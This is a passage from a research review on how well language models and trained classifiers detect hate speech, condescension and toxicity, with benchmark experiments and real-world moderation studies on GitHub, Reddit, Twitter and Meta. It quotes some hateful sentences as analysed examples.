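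Dragomir concludes that the models have trouble recognising what a speaker is doing with hateful words. The definitions didn't correct the errors, but because Dragomir varied nothing else, the thesis can't establish what caused them. Both models are also small and two years old. No results were found for larger or newer models on the same sentences and seven definitions.

The implied hate in HateCheck was easier to detect. Llama recognised 81% to 89% of it, depending on the definition. But examples such as "My dog is smarter than any woman could ever be" are much less subtle than an appeal for donations. Dragomir found that the models more often missed sentences that used comparison or indirect degradation, and that the definition mattered most for such borderline sentences.

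### Missing context

A model may lack two kinds of context. One is background knowledge, such as what a slang term means or what a political movement believes. The other is the situation, meaning who wrote the text, to whom, and in reply to what.

Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether background knowledge helps detect implicit hate speech in tweets from the *Latent Hatred* dataset. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) write a short note on the people, events and implied meanings in each tweet, without telling it that the note was for detecting hate speech. They then trained a small classifier on the tweets with and without these notes.

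Adding the notes raised the classifier's macro-F1 from 72 to as much as 75, averaged over ten runs, but the method of adding them mattered about as much as having them. The best of the four methods, which turned the tweet and the note into separate vectors, gave the 75. Joining the note to the end of the tweet gave 73, and two methods that mixed the texts more closely gave 71, slightly worse than using no note.

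The best version also made errors that the classifier that saw only the tweets had avoided. It missed 158 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 187 others as hateful. One of the tweets it missed was "Yes kill all Christians", perhaps because the long, neutral note diluted a short and obvious threat. Another tweet warned that becoming a "groyper" ruins people's lives, and the classifier labelled it hateful when given a note explaining that groypers are a far-right group.

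The experiment varies context but doesn't quite isolate it, because Gemini's notes also covered implied meanings and so gave the classifier part of the interpretation along with the facts. The small classifier lacked the background knowledge in the notes, but Gemini could supply it and still scored 70 when it labelled the tweets directly. A lack of background knowledge therefore can't be the main reason for Gemini's own errors.

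Information about the situation may matter more, since it can change the correct answer and models can't recover it if the post leaves it out. Brook and Markov describe an earlier study in which annotators called 18% of posts abusive when they saw the posts alone, but only 10% when they also saw the conversation.

*Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025) tested how context affects chat models' decisions using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of each example at once to measure the effect of each one. The study gave models a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts that varied in features such as the slurs used and the author's demographic group, then compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. Context affected the larger, more advanced models' decisions in much the same way as it affected people's,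 although demographic biases remained widespread. An earlier paper, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o's decisions reflected the norm that members of a marginalized group may use a slur they have reclaimed.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Chance and Chang, who also tested GPT-4o on reclaimed slurs. The difference may arise because GPT-4o was given the author's identity in the simulated posts, while Chance and Chang's basic prompt contained only a definition of the task. Their annotators had judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group. GPT-4o may be able to apply the norm when told who the speaker is, but have to guess otherwise. Real posts are also messier than simulated ones, which could explain part of the difference.

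Context could also change how the charity's sentence should be judged. It's condescending in a fundraising letter, but if a woman who once lived in the charity's shelter quoted it in a complaint, she would be criticizing the condescension. A moderator who saw only the quoted words couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### The form of the question

Of the five explanations, this one has the best experimental support. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The models included GPT-4o-mini (2024), Llama 4 (2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026). The definitions and basic instructions never changed, but the researchers varied three other choices:

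- The prompt asked about offensive language and hate speech separately, or about both together with either one first.
- The model received one tweet at a time, or six.
- The model gave only a label, or a label and its confidence.

Together these choices make 12 versions of the task. The researchers ran every model on every version three times to separate the effect of each choice from chance and from differences between models.

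A model's answers hardly changed when it repeated the same version of the prompt, with a median kappa of 0.91. The median kappa was 0.76 between different versions and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, while asking the model for its confidence raised it by 2.3 points.

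Grouping the tweets led three models to label more of them as hate speech and four to label fewer. Across all combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range came from the choice of model. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

People are also sensitive to such choices. Human annotators had labelled the same tweets using five different forms, and the share they labelled hateful had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the forms. For the models, the standard deviation was 5.1 points across the versions that, like the human forms, didn't ask for confidence. The comparison is approximate because the human and model versions weren't identical.

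The experiment shows that the form of the question changes the answers, but not that one form gives better answers. It's also unclear how far the results apply to subtle toxicity, because many of the tweets contain slurs or swearing and the analysis doesn't separate implied from open offence. The form of the question could matter more for subtle texts if they lie closer to a model's decision threshold.

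Splitting the question into parts may help. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) asked models about separate attributes of hate speech, then combined the answers with a statistical formula to predict a continuous hate score. This explained up to 71% of the variation in scores and did better than asking directly. However, such a formula is fitted to known scores, which gives it an advantage over a simple prompt. In the same study, telling models to answer as members of particular demographic groups made them less confident but didn't bring their answers closer to people's.

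The charity's sentence might look mild in a batch with five abusive tweets. A model would probably judge it more harshly if the researcher presented it alone and asked whether the writer treats the families as equals. If the two judgments differ, the result depends on the researcher's choice of format as well as on the model.

### Whether reasoning and size help

Step-by-step reasoning should help a model work out implications. For instance, a model that first writes down which group "one of those people" refers to can then judge the remark about them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, states that step-by-step reasoning significantly improves results on nuanced datasets.

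Ye and colleagues got more mixed results. Reasoning made the models rely somewhat less on profanity when they judged hateful sentences, but it also made them more likely to flag harmless sentences that contained profanity. When the researchers added profanity to clean, harmless sentences, reasoning reduced false alarms in the larger models but often increased them in the smaller ones. On a second, multilingual dataset, reasoning generally made the models worse at recognising hate when the prompt also included examples.

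Their prompt may have caused part of this. It told the models to check for profanity or offensive language before deciding whether the text was hateful, which draws attention to the cue the experiment was about. Asking first what the speaker is saying about the group might have produced different results.

*Tool-MCoT* (2026) describes a model that labelled a friendly birthday meme racist because it contained a reclaimed slur. When given reasoning and extra information from a tool, the model recognised the friendly context and changed its answer. This is one of two chosen examples, and the model received the reasoning and the tool's information together, so the example doesn't show which one helped. In earlier results, however, more reasoning often lowered the scores of GPT-5 (2025) on subtle ableism, and reasoning models were usually worse than ordinary ones at predicting how annotators would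 split.

Model size doesn't have a consistent effect on the share of errors that prompting corrects either. In Casanova and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 made fewer errors with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, but prompting corrected 31% of the larger model's errors and 38% of the smaller one's. Among the Mistral models, prompting corrected 44% of the 24-billion-parameter model's errors and 32% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. A low correction rate isn't always a bad sign, because a better model's remaining errors may be only on the hardest or most wrongly labelled texts.

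Ye and colleagues found that larger models reacted more strongly to added profanity, but the largest chat model they tested had only 14 billion parameters, and the models came from three different developers. In the conjoint experiment on simulated posts, which included far more capable models, the larger ones came closer to human judgement. In earlier tests on implicit hate, larger models often did better, but not always. Size seems to help more when the prompt provides the context a person would use.

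### Two opposite errors

Chat models miss kindly worded condescension and also flag charged but harmless text, including many tweets on which annotators are split. A threshold that is too strict or too loose can't explain both errors. A model that makes both at the same threshold is ranking some harmless texts as worse than some harmful ones. Changing the threshold mostly reduces one error while increasing the other, as Dragomir's results for Llama show. Under the definition from Croatian law, the model flagged 47% of the harmless sentences and missed 2% of the hateful ones. Under the definition based on Reddit's policy, it flagged 32% and missed 6%. The form of the question can shift the threshold in the same way.

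Of the five causes, only reacting to wording directly predicts both false alarms and misses, since harsh words would push a text up the ranking and kind words would push it down. The experiments show that profanity causes false alarms. They didn't test whether kind words cause misses, though that is a reasonable guess.

The other causes explain particular cases better. Missing context probably explains many false alarms on reclaimed slurs, because the right answer depends on who is speaking. It can't explain the false alarm on the sentence that calls "women are scum" hurtful, because that sentence contains all the context a reader needs. The model must have given the quoted words too much weight or failed to work out how the speaker was using them.

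Many misses may occur because the model applies its own standard for what counts as toxic. That would explain why GPT-4 Turbo (2023) recognised the prejudice in ableist comments but gave them lower toxicity ratings. On *Don't Patronize Me!*, GPT-4 missed plain cases of condescension even though the prompt defined it. It more plausibly missed those because it failed to work out what the text implied.

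Fine-tuned models also make both errors. RoBERTa made the same kind of mistake when it flagged the passage about the British health service, though the misleading cue was emotional language instead of profanity.

To separate these causes for condescension, researchers could vary tone and meaning independently, as Ye and colleagues did with profanity and hate:

| | Warm words | Harsh words |
|---|---|---|
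| Looks down on the families | "Thanks to our donors, even these families can dream of a better future." | "These hopeless families would rot without our donors." |
| Treats them as equals | "Our donors and these families rebuilt the playground together." | "The landlord left these families to freeze in filthy flats." |

A model that reacts only to wording will accept both sentences on the left and flag both on the right. A model that fails to work out implications will fail to flag the first sentence but should judge the landlord sentence correctly. If the error comes from the model's own standard, it will also fail to flag the first sentence, but it will correctly explain what "even" implies when asked. Searches of research from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment on condescending text.

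## Evidence from moderation in use

Researchers fill benchmarks with toxic texts so that they have enough to measure. On a real website, nearly all posts are harmless, and each community has its own rules. Studies of real communities can show how well a model performs under these conditions, and how often it would delete a harmless post or leave an insult up.

Outside researchers can't easily measure how accurate the platforms' own systems are, because platforms seldom publish their decisions post by post. Researchers have to label posts themselves or assume that a removed post broke the rules. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that assumption can be. Annotators labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, only 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, hardly more than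 among the rest. Anyone who used Twitter's removals to identify hate speech would therefore count four fifths of the hateful tweets as acceptable.

### ChatGPT on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers share code and discuss problems in public threads. Mishra and Chatterjee (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 1,597 comments. Earlier researchers had taken the comments from threads locked as "too heated" and labelled 102 of them toxic. The best prompt asked whether a comment contained any toxicity. With that prompt, the model caught 96 of the 102 toxic comments and also flagged 100 comments labelled harmless, for a recall of 94% and a precision of 49%.

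This result slightly overstates the model's performance, because Mishra and Chatterjee tried 15 prompts on the same comments and picked the best. An older detector built for software discussions had the opposite strengths on this dataset, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 42%.

Mishra and Chatterjee then read all 106 errors and attributed 46 of them to the annotators. The writer of one entitled comment complained that when he says some values are correct, "people should listen!!!" Another writer retaliated against an earlier remark with "Nobody accused you 'falsely' you clearly were not respectful". ChatGPT had flagged both comments, which the annotators had labelled harmless. If all 46 cases were like these, the model's precision would rise to 72%. But the researchers rechecked only the disagreements, so they couldn't find comments that the model and the annotators had both misjudged.

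Of the remaining errors, 23 were false alarms on comments with no offensive words, such as "You have nobody to blame but yourself." Another 16 involved sarcasm, and five depended on context. One of the six comments in the "nuanced toxicity" category was by someone who wrote that "it was a mistake trying to engage with you" and then locked the thread. The annotators called this comment toxic and the remark about blame harmless. It's hard to see why from the words alone, so the rest of the thread may have influenced them.

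### GPT-3.5 on 95 subreddits

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write and enforce their own rules. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions and rules of 95 subreddits and asked whether it would remove individual comments. For each subreddit, they aimed to use 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 the moderators had left up. The median precision was 83% and the median recall was 40%. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4 only in a separate test of toxicity detection, so these figures don't apply to GPT-4.

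Results varied widely between communities. On r/movies, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 95% and caught 68% of the removed comments. On r/askscience, where judging an answer may require expert knowledge, it caught only 11%. On a subreddit for sexual images, most of its errors were false alarms, often because it flagged the sexual content that the community exists to share. Crossmod, an older system trained on moderators' past removals, was 86% accurate, compared with 64% for GPT-3.5. As with condescension, a model learned more about local standards from examples of past decisions than from written rules.

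Updating the model also changed the results. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a median precision of 75% and a recall of 63%. With the same prompts and comments, the June version had the 83% and 40% reported above. A moderator who relied on the model would have missed many more violations of the same rules after the update.

### Why the two precision figures differ

The subreddit study's precision of 83% looks much better than the GitHub study's 49%, but most of the difference comes from the test sets. About 6% of the GitHub comments were toxic, while moderators had removed half of the Reddit comments. If $\pi$ is the share of comments that are toxic, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of harmless comments that the model flags, then

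$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

On GitHub, $r$ was 94% and $f$ was 6.7% (100 of 1,495 harmless comments). The table shows how precision changes if these rates stay the same and only the number of toxic comments varies.

| Toxic comments in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (balanced test) | 4,706 | 334 | 93% |
| 639 (GitHub test) | 601 | 626 | 49% |
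| 200 | 188 | 656 | 22% |
| 60 | 56 | 665 | 8% |

If the GitHub test had been balanced like the one on Reddit, precision would have been 93% rather than 49%. The last row is closest to ordinary conditions on GitHub, where Mishra and Chatterjee cite an estimate that six issues in 1,000 are toxic. That row probably overstates the false alarms, because comments from calmer threads should cause fewer of them than comments from heated ones. The older detector would do much better at that rate, catching about 25 toxic comments with 28 false alarms. A project that deleted flagged comments automatically would be better off with the older detector, even though ChatGPT had the higher F1 score in the study.

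The two tasks also use different labels. The GitHub labels record whether researchers considered a comment toxic, while the Reddit labels record whether a moderator removed it for any reason. Moderators may remove a comment because it is off topic or factually wrong, which probably explains part of GPT-3.5's low recall on Reddit.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of rarity directly. In late 2023 they collected new comments from 62 of the subreddits, where moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. Precision fell from 83% to 6.2%, and average recall fell from 43% to 29%. The median precision and recall on the balanced test imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 8% of the acceptable comments. With that rate, a recall of 29% and 2% of comments removed, the formula predicts a precision of about 7%, close to the observed 6.2%.

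Even so, 6.2% probably understates how often the flags were justified. A comment may stay up because a moderator approved it or because nobody saw it. When two raters reviewed GPT-3.5's errors on r/worldnews, they agreed with the model on 48% of its false alarms, including a comment that called someone a "fucking idiot". If that rate held for the live comments, precision would be about 51%. Judging from the available labels, the tool could be anything from nearly useless to right half the time. In the Crossmod study, moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments that they had left up.

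Some of the remaining errors on r/worldnews came from subtle wording. For example, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged a reply that mocked another user's antisemitism with the phrase "your Jew Boogeyman". About a fifth of its misses involved sarcasm, but it also missed plain insults, such as "Not sure what that has to do with free speech you moron."

Kumar and colleagues reran the model on its errors from the live test, this time including the comment that each reply answered. This corrected 40% of the false alarms but only 6% of the misses. They didn't rerun the comments it had judged correctly, so they can't say how many of those it would have got wrong with the extra context.

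In the separate toxicity test, GPT-4 (2023) classified 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic. Its accuracy was 73%, the same as GPT-3.5's and better than Perspective API's 66%. Many of the toxic comments it missed contained no direct insult or threat, such as "There is hunger and illiteracy in the land. Only in Nigeria." It was also less likely to flag apparent jokes and opinions. The largest group of its false alarms contained swearing, slurs or stereotypes that the annotators had considered harmless in context.

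Searches of research from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the GitHub or subreddit study with a newer chat model.

### A full day of Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues provide the best evidence on how a recent model performs on a realistic mix of posts. Three people labelled each tweet in samples covering eight languages, and only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Given no examples, GPT-5.1 (2025) achieved high recall only at very low precision. Trained classifiers and Perspective API also failed to achieve both high precision and high recall.

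When only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, even a very good classifier can have low precision. If it catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the others, only 5% of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 380 non-hateful tweets. The classifiers' false alarms were mostly tweets that used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. The classifiers also wrongly flagged tweets that quoted hate, as small chat models did in the HateCheck experiments.

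The trained classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets than for deciding which to remove. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A person who read only those would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers in this test, so the study doesn't show how well it would rank tweets.

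According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically use small models first and save the large one for unclear cases. Filtering first also helps because hateful posts are rare. About 4.5% of the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets are hateful, and the classifier that had a precision of 5% on all tweets would have a precision of 46% on these. In practice the gain would be smaller, since harmless tweets that fool one model are more likely than others to fool the next. Hateful posts that the small model scores low would also never reach the large model, and Perspective gives low scores to many microaggressions.

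Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter's reported number of moderators could have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate by reviewing tweets ranked by predicted hate and early engagement. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They conclude that so much hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of technical limits. That is convincing for hate in general, but the study doesn't give separate results for implied hate, which may rank lower.

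### A language model as the judge

Because human labels are expensive, researchers and companies increasingly use a chat model's judgments of what is hateful to evaluate other systems. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, from September 2026, tested this practice with GPT-5-mini (2025) on texts about 34 identity groups, all written by older language models. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels on 86.4% of the texts. It wrongly flagged 748 texts as hateful and missed 270 hateful ones, so a detector that agreed with people would look too lenient when evaluated against GPT-5-mini's labels.

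A trained classifier called TweetHate had the same accuracy as GPT-5-mini on the same texts (86.6%) but higher precision (89% compared with 82%). GPT-5-mini's F1 score was 0.96 on texts about Christians but about 0.76 on texts about Asian and Black people, so the average overstates how reliable its labels are for groups that are frequent targets of hate.

In a second check, the researchers labelled 900 newly generated texts themselves. Agreement was 87.6%, and there were again more false alarms (58) than misses (19). The repeated pattern suggests that GPT-5-mini applies a stricter standard than the human annotators.

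Nearly half of the texts in the main test were hateful. GPT-5-mini flagged about 18% of the harmless ones, and if it did the same on Twitter, where hateful posts are much rarer, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would be higher because ordinary tweets are much easier to classify than the test texts, many of which discuss a minority group or contain profanity without being hateful. Still, the 86.4% result is weak evidence of how the model would perform as a moderator.

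### Systems that disagree with each other

A platform's choice of moderation system can matter as much as its written rules. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used templates to build more than 1.3 million sentences, combining the names of 125 groups with hateful, neutral or positive phrases. They compared how seven systems scored the sentences, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024), Perspective API, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral.

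OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.42, while Mistral's gave the same sentences 0.94. Part of this gap exists because each system defines its scores differently. Mistral's service appears to flag sentences above 0.63 and OpenAI's above 0.40. The disagreement was clearer on praise that contained a slur, in sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was a racial slur against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Fasching and Lelkes call such sentences implicit hate speech, although the slur makes them openly toxic in the usual sense.

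On average, the systems gave lower scores to hateful sentences about social class (0.58) and education (0.56) than to those about sexual orientation (0.82). Many hate speech policies don't protect the poor or the uneducated, so the lower scores may be deliberate. They would still be a problem for anyone using these systems to find contempt towards poor people.

Fasching and Lelkes didn't collect human ratings of the sentences, so they can show that the systems disagree but not which one is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both work, they are now comparing the systems with human judgements. Templates also can't reproduce coded language, which the systems may disagree about even more.

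A system built for moderation isn't necessarily a safer choice. In their November 2026 audit, Chance and Chang found that whether a system was purpose-built explained little about how it handled reclaimed slurs. The one advantage of the systems that took their policy from the prompt was that users could adjust them and not the others. Searches of research from 2025 and 2026 found no audit that measured implied hostility or condescension separately on a live platform.

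### Meta's move to AI review

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce the rules on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps (Meta, 2026). It planned to introduce them over several years, once they had consistently outperformed its existing methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. People would still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. By June, the company said that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026). It reportedly aimed for more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026).

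Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. If both results are right, Meta didn't simply make the systems stricter or more lenient. The comparison would also be fairer than most benchmarks, because the alternative to an AI moderator is a human reviewer, who can make mistakes when tired or overworked.

Employees gave the *Guardian* a very different account in November, summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). They said that the systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. The *Guardian* article, quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), describes "skeleton teams", some of which had lost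 half or two thirds of their staff.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose that 80 of every 100 mistakes by human reviewers concern scams and 20 concern jokes and slang. A system that halved the mistakes about scams and doubled the others would make 80 mistakes instead of 100, but it would look like a failure to anyone who handled the jokes and slang. The early successes in Meta's March announcement all concern problems such as scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. Meta also claims that the systems can adapt to code words and slang, but gives no figures for this.

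The employees' evidence also has weaknesses. The employees are anonymous, they may have seen mostly the cases that went wrong, and their colleagues were losing their jobs. Some of the problems they describe, such as slow corrections, could come from the staff cuts rather than the AI. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing error rates for each language and type of violation and explaining how it decided which answers were correct.

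### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into moderation by large language models on October 1, 2026. Its announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), says the resulting report will offer guidance to the whole industry. The Board says these models could reduce wrongful removals, give users clearer explanations and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also warns that they are prone to bias and false statements and struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

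The Board has asked the public how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could test and audit it. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it could use evidence in its report that independent researchers can't obtain, although it didn't promise in its announcement to publish error rates.
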